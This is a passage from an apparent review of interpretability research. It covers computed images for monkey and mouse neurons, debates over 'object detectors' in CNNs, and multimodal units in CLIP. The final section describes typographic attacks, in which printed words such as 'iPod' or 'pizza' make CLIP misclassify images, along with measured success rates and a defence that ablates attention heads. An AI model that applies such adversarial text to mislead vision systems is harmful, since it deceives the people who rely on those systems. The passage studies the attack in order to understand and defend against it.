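As with artificial units, some details of an evolved picture may come from the generator. To check the method against a known answer, Ponce and colleagues used it in one monkey's primary visual cortex (V1), the area where Hubel and Wiesel found simple cells. The stripes in the evolved pictures tended to match the orientation that each site preferred in a separate test with gratings, so it is unlikely that the generator determines the result, at least for orientation. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports newer experiments that run two generators in parallel, which helps to separate the cell's preferences from the biases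 of a single generator.

### Images computed on a model of the cell

Searching for a living cell's preferred image is slow, because at about four pictures a second, a monkey would need more than 80 hours to see 1.2 million photographs. Researchers can instead record the cell's responses to a few hundred or a few thousand pictures and train a network to predict them. This network, often called a digital twin, can predict responses to millions of other pictures and supply a gradient for feature visualisation.

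In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) computed images to control neural activity in V4, an area in the middle of the macaque's visual pathway. Their model predicted the activity at each recording site from the internal activations of AlexNet. They showed the monkeys images meant to push a site's activity beyond its natural maximum, and succeeded at 68 per cent of the sites, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. In a harder task, they tried to make one site in a group of 5 to 40 highly active while keeping the others quiet. They achieved some independent control, even of sites with overlapping receptive fields, but described the method as "not yet perfect".

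The natural maximum depends on which pictures the monkeys were shown. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which uses recordings from three monkeys made with this method, describes the naturalistic set as 640 greyscale pictures, each showing a computer-drawn object, such as a car or a face, on an unrelated natural background. Some sites might have responded more strongly to a photograph outside this set, so the result does not show that the computed images evoke stronger responses than anything a monkey could naturally see.

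In 2019, Walker and colleagues introduced a similar procedure for mouse V1, called an "inception loop", and computed one most exciting image for each cell. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, extended it to twenty images per cell. On the first day they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of cells at once by calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects fluorescence that rises when a cell fires. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict the responses and computed new images. On the second day they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same cells.

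Across 33,714 cells from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses to new photographs was 0.71, after allowing for random variation in the cells' responses. The twenty images for each cell had to differ from one another as much as possible, while each kept at least 85 per cent of the predicted response to that cell's most exciting image. In 500 living cells from eight mice, the images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting image, a little below the prediction.

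Ding and colleagues also selected photographs that were closer, pixel by pixel, to the most exciting image than any of the varied images they had computed. In living cells, these photographs drew only 63 per cent of the response to the varied images, though they had been chosen for their likeness to the most exciting image and not for the strength of the response. Strong natural stimuli appear to be rare, since only 0.006 per cent of 41 million pieces of photographs reached the 85 per cent level in the model.

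### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

The twenty images showed which changes a cell tolerates. For some cells, the images were almost identical, as expected of a simple cell. For a few, the stripes kept their orientation but changed position, as expected of a complex cell. Many cells showed what Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance, in which one part of the receptive field requires a particular pattern, while the other responds to almost any piece of a preferred texture.

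To test this description, the team built new images from a fixed pattern and random pieces of texture. Living cells responded to these images 86 per cent as strongly as to the original varied images, and 31 per cent as strongly to images made entirely of texture. Recordings with electrodes gave similar results, and cells with more signs of contamination by neighbours did not show the effect more strongly. It is therefore unlikely that the effect came from mixing the signals of two cells.

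The mouse cells resemble some early units in InceptionV1 that researchers named "high-low frequency detectors", because they respond when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other only coarse detail or none. A furry animal in front of a blurred background produces this pattern. In the images computed for 1,200 mouse cells, the texture part had finer detail than the fixed part in 77 per cent of cells and coarser detail in about 5 per cent.

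Reports of high-low frequency detectors in the mouse are therefore right that the cells and the units share a preference, but wrong if they treat the two as the same. The mouse cells also require a particular pattern in the fixed part, and many respond to differences in orientation. Ding and colleagues replaced the bird and the background in photographs of birds with different stripes. In 39 per cent of cells the most effective picture had a boundary between fine and coarse stripes of the same orientation, in 22 per cent a boundary between two orientations, and in 38 per cent both. These responses came from the model, so the evidence that the cells detect the boundaries of objects is weaker than the evidence for the two-part structure, which the team tested in mice.

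The case is also a poor example of physiologists using a network to decide what to look for. Ding and colleagues searched for any changes that left a response strong, not specifically for cells that prefer fine detail beside coarse, and the two-part structure appeared in the results. This makes the resemblance more interesting, because nobody had selected the cells to match the network. They used convolutional networks to find the structure, but a model with a different design produced similar images. A closer comparison would show the same set of boundaries to InceptionV1 and to living mice. Cammarata and colleagues ran such a test with drawn curves, but only on the network.

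### Cells described in words

A person still has to interpret a computed image. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini, to describe what each cell prefers. They worked with digital twins of 438 cells in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each cell, they used the twin to select the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses from a set of 1.2 million. Gemini summarised captions of these photographs in a short hypothesis, such as a preference for a glossy, eye-like shape. An image generator then produced new pictures from the hypothesis, and the twin predicted the cell's response to them. The team also adjusted each picture's position, size and angle to suit the cell.

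They did the same for the photographs with the lowest predicted responses, but only for cells active enough at rest for a drop in activity to be informative. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a related method that computes both the least and the most exciting images. The table shows the share of cells for which the best picture reached the top or bottom 5 per cent of predicted responses to photographs.

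| Area and target | Pictures drawn from the description | Random photographs, adjusted in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5 per cent | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5 per cent | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5 per cent | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom 5 per cent | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about what the model cells prefer. In V1 they mentioned orientation and the fineness of stripes, which physiologists already knew to matter there. But the top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, so a picture can pass without being close to the best. Using the top 1 per cent instead lowers the figure for V4 to 84.4 per cent. The descriptions can also miss part of a cell's behaviour. For the cell that preferred eye-like shapes, the new pictures did not fully show that background colour made little difference.

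A more serious limitation is that Lad and colleagues did not show the new pictures to monkeys. They used the same twin to choose the photographs and to evaluate the pictures made from them. If the twin wrongly predicted that a cell responds to eyes, the language model would describe eyes, the generator would draw eyes, and the twin would again predict a response, even though the living cell might stay silent.

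### A preferred image for the face area

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain scans. The scans, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measure changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the combined activity of large numbers of cells. TRIBE v2 predicts these measurements at about 20,000 points on the cortex, using the activations of a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that raise the average prediction for one region while keeping the average for the rest of the cortex low.

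For the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, all five searches produced eyes, noses or other facial features. Bladon and Bent used no image generator, so these features cannot have come from one. From V1 to V4, the patterns in the images became larger and more organised. For a region that responds to scenes, the images showed only parallel lines, which they did not claim to recognise as places.

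TRIBE v2 predicted a response of 0.339 to the best computed image for the face area, about four times the 0.080 it predicted for a photograph of a face. A drawing of a face scored 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The ratio is rough because it depends on a single photograph and on where the scale puts zero. If responses are measured from the noise score instead, the ratio is about 3.6. Bladon and Bent scanned nobody for the study, so the result shows only what TRIBE v2 has learned about the face area. The area itself might respond no more to the computed image than to the photograph.

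### Good predictions and shared mechanisms

A computed image is a harder test of a model than another set of photographs. Suppose a cell's response is the average of two neighbouring pixels, but a model of the cell computes 3 times the first pixel minus 2 times the second, like the two-pixel unit described earlier. The model is correct whenever the pixels are equal. If both are 2, for example, the cell and the model both give 2. Neighbouring pixels are nearly equal in most photographs, so the model's predictions for those photographs are nearly correct. But for the model's preferred image, with pixel values of 3 and −2, the model predicts 13 and the cell's response is 0.5.

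*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* reports a similar result in monkeys. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial examples. Models built on the two networks predicted the responses of IT cells to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to compute images meant to set a recording site's firing to a series of levels, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The resistant version's images changed the firing precisely as intended, far better than the ordinary version's did.

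The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes such experiments as a way to gather causal evidence about the link between artificial and biological networks. The experiments show that changing the picture changes the cell's firing, and that the model can predict this change even for pictures unlike any it was trained on. This is good evidence that the model and the cell respond to similar features, but much weaker evidence of how either produces its response.

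For example, one circuit might compare two inputs and output the larger. Another might take the second input and add the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it. With inputs of 6 and 2, the second circuit outputs 2 + 4 = 6, and with 2 and 6 it outputs 6 + 0 = 6. The two circuits give the same output for every possible input, so an experimenter could not tell them apart by showing them pictures. The experimenter could tell them apart by removing the part that calculates the difference, because the second circuit would then always output its second input.

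The models of living cells also differ from the brain. Ding and colleagues' network has a core of three convolutional layers. In the mouse, signals pass through the retina and a relay before reaching V1, where cells also signal one another. Evidence about mechanism has to come from the cells' wiring as well as their responses.

Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a data set that combines recordings from more than 75,000 mouse cells with a map of their connections made by electron microscopy. Within the upper layers of V1, cells that receive a connection tended to be more invariant than the cells that send it, as expected from Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, in which complex cells collect signals from simple ones. The connections were measured directly, but each cell's invariance was calculated on its digital twin.

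## Object detectors in convolutional networks

The designers of an image classifier assign a category to each output unit, but not to the hidden units in the layers between the pixels and the output. Researchers have nevertheless reported hidden units that respond to cats, lamps or buses, and they call these units object detectors. Whether a unit deserves the name depends heavily on the measure researchers use, because the same unit can score nearly perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

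### The cat unit

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), inspired by the idea of grandmother cells, asked in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* whether a network could develop a detector for one kind of object from unlabelled pictures. They argued that if it could, a baby could at least in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on ten million pictures, each a frame from a different YouTube video, using 1,000 machines for three days. Training adjusted the weights so that each stage could rebuild its input from a sparse set of features, an aim close to Olshausen and Field's.

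Each unit in the network received input from a small region, but units in different places had different weights, so the network was not convolutional in the usual sense. This makes a unit more like a single cell than a convolutional filter is.

Le and colleagues looked for a face detector by testing every unit on 37,000 pictures, about 35 per cent of which showed faces. They tried 20 thresholds for each unit, counted a picture as a face if the activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the best result. The best unit classified 81.7 per cent of the pictures correctly. In similar tests, the best unit for human bodies scored 76.7 per cent, and the best unit for cat faces, which became famous as the "cat neuron", scored 74.8 per cent.

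The cat unit's score is less impressive given that always answering "no cat" would have been right 64.8 per cent of the time, since only 10,000 of the 28,409 test pictures showed cat faces. The unit made about 7,200 mistakes, compared with 10,000 for that strategy. Training did help, as the best unit in the untrained network scored only 66 per cent. When the team removed pictures with detectable faces from the training set, the best face unit's score fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent. A network can therefore develop a preference for faces without labelled pictures, but the cat unit was too unreliable to count as a grandmother cell even for cats in general.

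### Grandmother cells in AlexNet

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) asked whether convolutional networks contain grandmother cells, such as a unit that responds strongly to all cats and to nothing else. They objected to judging a unit by the few pictures that activate it most, because a unit whose top ten pictures all show cats may still ignore most other cats.

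One study tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a copy of AlexNet on objects cropped from photographs, in 20 classes. For each unit and class, the researchers gradually lowered a threshold on the unit's response and recorded precision, the share of pictures above the threshold that belonged to the class, and recall, the share of the class's pictures that were above the threshold. A grandmother cell would keep both high. For most classes, precision fell sharply even at modest recall. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had units that resembled grandmother cells.

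Agrawal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of some units. To reach 90 per cent of the performance achieved with all 256, a classifier needed about 15 units for people and 20 for cats, but 80 for birds and 100 for cows. They concluded that the layer has a few units like grandmother cells but mostly uses a distributed code.

### Lamps and buildings in a network for scenes

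Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked for object detectors in a network trained without object labels. They used AlexNet's design and trained the network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Since scenes consist of objects, they expected that a network might need to detect objects to name scenes.

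For each unit, Zhou and colleagues selected the 60 pictures that activated it most and kept only the region responsible for the activation. They estimated the size of this region by covering a picture with a small random patch in about 5,000 positions and measuring how much the activation changed. This is similar to mapping a cell's receptive field with a spot of light. In the last pooling layer, the regions were about 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's connections allowed up to 195.

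Online workers then named what the 60 regions had in common and marked those that did not fit. Zhou and colleagues defined a unit's precision as the share of regions that fit. They analysed units with a precision above 75 per cent, which made up about 60 per cent of each layer. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type. Another 115 did not detect objects.

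The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguishes scenes (0.84) than with how often it appears in them (0.54). This is good evidence that the units reflect the network's task and not just what is common in its photographs. The evidence that any one unit detects lamps reliably is weaker, because the precision score covers only the top 60 pictures. The workers also chose each description after seeing the pictures, so any common theme could count.

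### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept. For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection. The positions above the threshold form the unit's region in each picture. They then compared this region with the pixels labelled with each concept, adding up the pixels over many pictures:

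overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

The overlap score is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they share nothing. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector and is named after the concept with the highest score.

This is a low threshold. If the unit's region and the concept's region each contain 1,000 pixels and share 100 of them, the overlap is 100/1,900, or about 0.053. The unit then counts as a detector although nine tenths of its region lies outside the concept. But a much higher threshold would exclude some good detectors, because the size of the unit's region does not depend on the concept. If a concept covers 10,000 pixels and all 1,000 pixels of the unit's region lie inside it, the overlap is only 0.1.

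Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore better for comparing networks than for describing a single unit. They also asked online raters to judge the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

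Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, which together contained the same information. The mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. The same low threshold applied to the mixtures, so it does not explain all the units' labels.

### Six measures of one unit

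Precision over the top pictures and the overlap score both leave out much of a unit's behaviour. Signal detection theory, which physiologists and psychologists also use, covers all the pictures. It sorts them into hits (pictures of the class above the threshold), misses (pictures of the class below it), false alarms (other pictures above it, called false positives in an ROC curve) and correct rejections (other pictures below it).

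Suppose researchers test a unit that may detect lamps on a million pictures, of which 1,000 show lamps. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 50 show lamps. The unit's mean activation is *a* = 2.0 for pictures with lamps and *b* = 0.2 for the rest. Its activation exceeds a certain threshold for half the pictures with lamps and 1 per cent of the others.

| Measure | Formula | Lamp unit |
|---|---|---|
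| Precision over the top 60 | pictures of the class among the top 60 / 60 | 0.83 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), the index from the first section | 0.82 |
| Hit rate, or recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | 0.01 |
| Informedness | hit rate − false-alarm rate | 0.49 |
| Strict local selectivity | lowest activation for the class > highest activation for any other picture | No |

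The threshold lets through 500 pictures of lamps and 9,990 other pictures, so under 5 per cent of the pictures that pass show lamps, even though the first two scores suggest an excellent lamp detector. Raising the threshold so that only the top 60 pictures pass removes nearly all the false alarms, but the unit then misses 950 of the 1,000 lamps.

The share of lamps among the pictures that pass also depends on how common lamps are. If half the million pictures showed lamps, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would make that share 98 per cent. A low share may therefore result as much from the collection as from the unit. The hit rate and false-alarm rate do not depend on how common the class is, so they are better for comparing units tested on different collections.

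### The tests on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied these measures to 5,210 hidden units of AlexNet: 233 from the last convolutional layer, and 2,738 and 2,239 from the two fully connected layers after it. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The team included Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, and Nguyen, who had developed image generators for feature visualisation.

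No unit was strictly selective for any class. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 units had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit in that layer had a mean selectivity of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the photographs that activated it most was orangutans, at 14 per cent. Mean selectivity gives such results partly because many photographs do not activate a unit at all. If a unit is activated by one photograph of a chainsaw and no other photograph, its mean selectivity for chainsaws is 1.

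The most selective units responded to monarch butterflies. For one, 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarchs, and its mean selectivity was 0.92. By Zhou and colleagues' standard it would be a monarch detector, but those 59 photographs were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's pictures that activate a unit more strongly than any picture outside the class. The highest share for any unit was 8 per cent, again for monarchs.

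Another monarch unit had the highest informedness, 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the photographs above its best threshold do not show monarchs, and they call this its false-alarm rate. The term usually means the share of non-monarch photographs that are above the threshold, which is at most 9 per cent for a unit with this informedness. At 9 per cent, about 65,000 other photographs would be above the threshold, along with at most 1,241 monarchs. Other photographs could therefore make up at most about 98 per cent of those above the threshold, slightly less than Gale and colleagues report. The unit separates monarchs from most other things quite well, but a strong activation is still poor evidence of a monarch because monarchs are so rare in the collection.

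The team also tested whether people recognise objects in preferred images. For each of 3,299 units, five or six participants looked at 100 images made with one of Nguyen's generators and said whether the images shared an object, animal or place. If so, they named it.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | Names that matched the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
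| Last convolutional | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only units with consistent answers, about eleven in the last convolutional layer. The output layer serves as a control because its units have known categories. Participants usually recognised those categories, so the method can reveal an object when a unit has one. For hidden units, clear images were rare and often did not match the photograph that activated the unit most.

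Gale and colleagues used 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses, to test units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. All these units responded more to buses on average than to other things, but buses never made up more than 58 per cent of the 100 photographs that activated a unit most. In the version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest overlap score for buses had no buses among its top 100.

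Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, although they accept that what counts as an object detector is a matter of choice. One standard they consider reasonable is that a unit must have a threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. The lamp unit does not meet this standard at either threshold considered above.

Gale and colleagues' tests were stricter in some respects than those of Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues let workers choose any description, while Gale and colleagues counted only photographs from a single ImageNet class. ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a good detector of dogs in general would have low precision for each breed. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so if a bus detector responds to a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light",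 the response counts as a false alarm. These differences could explain some low scores, but not why a supposed detector of monarch butterflies failed to respond to many of them.

### Fully selective units in recurrent networks

Bowers bases his claim that artificial networks sometimes learn grandmother units on recurrent rather than convolutional networks. In a recurrent network, some activations from one step feed back into the next, so the network can retain earlier inputs. According to Gale and colleagues, Bowers and three colleagues trained small recurrent networks as models of human short-term memory in 2014 and 2016, and found many units that were strictly selective for one letter or word. For example, one unit responded more strongly to every input containing the letter "j" than to any input without it.

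Such units appeared when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers and his colleagues explain this by the "superposition catastrophe", the confusion that arises when a distributed code has to represent several things at once. In the distributed code of the four-cell example from the first section, a cup activates cells A, B and C, and a dog activates B, C and D. Together they activate all four cells, but so do a house and a tree. In the local code, the cup and the dog together activate only A and B, which no other pair does.

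On this account, AlexNet does not need strictly selective units because it has to name only one object per picture. Even if a photograph contains several objects, they activate different positions in a convolutional layer's maps, so their patterns need not mix. The brain, however, has to keep several things in mind at once, and Bowers and his colleagues suggest this could explain why some cortical cells are so selective.

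The same kind of network developed selective units under one training condition but not the other, which supports this explanation. The comparison with AlexNet is weaker support because, as Gale and colleagues point out, the recurrent networks were much smaller, so size could also explain the difference. Other researchers have reported highly selective units in image-generating networks, which do not face the superposition problem, but Gale and colleagues had not yet applied their measures to those units.

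### Detectors of parts and textures

A unit that is a poor detector of whole objects may still detect something simpler. Suppose a collection has a thousand equally large classes, and wheels are visible in every photograph from 60 vehicle classes and in no others. A unit that responds to all the photographs with wheels, and only to those, is a perfect wheel detector. As a detector of school buses, one of the 60 classes, it has a hit rate of 1, a false-alarm rate of 59/999, or about 0.06, and an informedness of 0.94. However, 98 per cent of the photographs that activate it do not show a school bus. These scores are close to those of the best monarch unit.

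Gale and colleagues suggest that one of the monarch units responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. Low scores in either study therefore do not show that a unit has no clear function.

But this reply does not support the name "object detector" or any label that names a whole object. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), people labelled the units of AlexNet, and raters accepted the labels of 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Of these labels, 114 named objects, 21 scenes, 23 textures, 16 parts, 12 colours and 8 materials. The reply works for the last four groups, which total 59 units. For the 114 units with object labels, anyone who makes the reply has to propose a different feature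 and test it, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves.

Researchers use the term "object detector" loosely. Feucht and Bau describe a later version of Network Dissection in which a second network marks the concepts in each picture, so people do not have to label the pixels. It found "object detectors" in VGG-16 for planes, heads and fur, but only planes are whole objects.

### Automatic labels and checks on them

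Network Dissection can only name concepts in its collection, so a unit that responds to anything else gets a poor score or the wrong name. Newer methods don't need hand-labelled pixels. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to choose a description from a list of words. MILAN uses a network trained to write descriptions, and MAIA uses an AI agent that runs a series of experiments on a unit.

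Ji and colleagues used generated pictures to test the labels that several methods gave to units in a late layer of ResNet-50. A picture passed if it activated the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do. The average pass rate was 45 per cent for labels from Network Dissection, 46 per cent for MILAN, 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect and 86 per cent for Ji and colleagues' own method. The last figure is partly due to selection, because their method skips units without a clear preference and discards labels that score below the average. Without the step that checks the labels, their pass rate was 73 per cent.

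Some newer labels name a texture where older methods name an object. One unit that other methods had labelled "dog" is described as responding to a "short dense coat", and another as responding to bristles instead of brushes. These labels fit the idea that many supposed object detectors respond to parts or textures, but they are selected examples and don't show how common such units are.

The activation test roughly measures a unit's hit rate at a threshold that 1 per cent of ordinary photographs pass. The lamp unit would score about 50 per cent, similar to the averages for the older methods. Even a unit with a hit rate of 86 per cent would respond strongly to 860 pictures of lamps and 9,990 other pictures from the million, so only about 8 per cent of the pictures that strongly activate it would show lamps. A label can therefore pass this test while describing only a small part of what activates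 the unit.

The test also depends on how well the generator can produce images like those the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite images, Ji and colleagues' rate fell to 75 per cent and CLIP-Dissect's to 43 per cent. The generated pictures looked very different from real satellite images, so the lower rates may reflect poor pictures rather than wrong labels.

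## Person neurons in CLIP

Researchers had searched for object detectors in classifiers trained on photographs with category labels. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on pictures with captions, which often name people, places and fictional characters. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that some of CLIP's hidden units respond to one such subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. They called these units "multimodal neurons", and those that respond to a particular person "person neurons". They compared these units with the human brain cells that fire for Halle Berry or Jennifer Aniston.

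### How CLIP learned to match pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained both on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet. At each step, the computer takes a batch of pairs and scores how well every picture matches every caption. A batch of four pairs, for example, gives sixteen scores, of which four belong to true pairs. Backpropagation then adjusts both networks to raise those four scores relative to the other twelve.

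Once CLIP is trained, a user can sort pictures into new categories by writing a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a pizza", and choosing the caption that best matches each picture.

The caption of a politician's photograph often includes the politician's name, so a network that distinguishes politicians' faces can match photographs to captions better. Recognising words in a picture also helps, because the caption of a photographed shop sign may repeat the sign's text. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read text in images.

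### Preferred images, photographs and printed words

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the picture network, just before CLIP combines the activations for comparison with captions. They concentrated on a mid-sized version with about 2,560 units in that layer, but found multimodal units in every version they examined. For each unit, they looked at its preferred images and at which pictures from a large collection, and which English words printed as images, activated it most. Typed text enters only the caption network, so these units respond to a word only if it appears in the picture.

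Because an ordinary search for a preferred image may show only one of the things a unit responds to, the team steered the search towards a theme such as faces, logos or text. They first trained a simple classifier to distinguish pictures of the theme from other pictures, using activations in an earlier layer. If *g*ᵢ is the activation of the *i*-th unit in that layer, *w*ᵢ is the classifier's weight for it, and *f* is the activation of the unit under study, the search maximises

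*f* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ(∂*f*/∂*g*ᵢ)

The derivative ∂*f*/∂*g*ᵢ measures how much the studied unit's activation rises when *g*ᵢ rises. If the unit ignores letters, this derivative is zero for the earlier units that detect them, so adding letters to the image does not help. But if the unit responds to letters even slightly, the added term can make them prominent. Printed words are a better test of how strongly a unit responds to text, because nobody has optimised them to activate that unit.

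The team sampled 50 units and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things) and 6 per cent unexplained. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64 to 88 per cent. The researchers made these judgements themselves, from the images and words that activate each unit most, so the figures don't show how well the descriptions fit weaker activations or whether other people would have agreed.

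### The Spider-Man unit

Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man unit while looking through the pictures that activated units most. It responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comics and drawings of the character, and other heroes and villains from his stories. It also responds to real spiders, spider-shaped icons and images of the word "spider". The article contrasts it with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

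The team presented the Spider-Man unit beside the human cell that responded to Halle Berry. The pictures and words that activated that cell had only Berry in common, whereas most of what activates the Spider-Man unit is related to spiders. A unit for spiders in general would respond to much of the same material, although that would not explain the response to the other characters. The Spider-Man unit is therefore a good example of a unit that responds to both pictures and words, but a weaker example of one that responds to a single individual.

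### The Donald Trump unit

The team found a unit for Donald Trump in every version of CLIP they studied. It responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, to "Make America Great Again" hats and to the words "The Wall".

To see what activates this unit at different strengths, Nick Cammarata divided its activation range into equal intervals and sampled a fixed number of images from each. He sorted about 650 images into categories by hand without seeing the activations. More than 90 per cent of the images with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Such a high value would practically never occur in a bell-shaped distribution, but CLIP's activations have a distribution with much longer tails.

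This measures precision, and the team notes that it does not measure recall. Like the hypothetical lamp unit, the Trump unit could score well while missing most pictures of Trump.

A second experiment reduced this problem by selecting images by person instead of by activation. The team searched the internet for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches at a microphone and kept only those that showed the face clearly. The unit responded most strongly to Trump and more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him. Because the setting was similar for everyone, a microphone or a podium cannot explain the difference. The team was struck by how well the responses matched their own sense of who is associated with Trump, but they had no independent measure of association to check the responses against.

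Some images gave the unit a negative value before the rectifier, including pictures of Martin Luther King, rainbow flags, the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, and the video game *Fortnite*. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team collected ten more for each topic from an image search. These gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The rectifier sets all these negative values to zero.

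Labelling images across the whole range of activations also showed that naming a unit after the images that activate it most strongly can be misleading. One unit responds most strongly to the flags, names and other symbols of East African countries. At moderate activations, which are much more common, it seems to respond mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

### People without a unit

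CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it recognises and represents them through combinations of units, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump unit helps represent Pence. Goh and colleagues found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they did find one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her.

Which people have units varies between versions of CLIP. The team thinks that a person is more likely to have one if they appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions. They suggest that Hillary Clinton might also have had a unit if OpenAI had collected the data in 2016 instead of 2019. This is plausible, but they did not train a second model to test it.

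OpenAI reported in its announcement of the findings that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood. But the researchers found no San Francisco unit, and the city did not seem to correspond to a simple combination such as "California" and "city". CLIP may therefore recognise a person or place even if it has no unit for them.

### When a written word overrides the picture

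Because CLIP responds to both things and their names, a written word can make it misclassify a picture. When Goh and colleagues attached a handwritten note saying "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also printed the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua. The probability of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent, and that of "pizza" rose to 83.7 per cent. They call such manipulations typographic attacks.

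"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measured how often the errors occur by printing text over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same eight places. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations then assigned each altered photograph to an ImageNet category.

| Text added to the photograph | Category the text was meant to produce | Photographs assigned to that category |
|---|---|---|
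| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. The researchers chose words they expected to work, so random words would probably work less often. Later models are also vulnerable. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 models that handle both pictures and language, in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 per cent.

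OpenAI attributes the piggy-bank error to a "finance" unit that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". But adding dollar signs to a picture changes the activations of many units, so the error does not show how much the finance unit contributes.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied versions of CLIP built as vision transformers. Attention heads in these models gather information from different parts of the image, and the researchers looked for heads that focus on written text. Switching off such heads, about a tenth of the total or fewer, raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on one set of pictures with misleading words. Accuracy fell by less than one point on the same kind of pictures without added words. Reading and recognising objects are therefore partly separable in these models, even though both affect how an image is matched with a caption.

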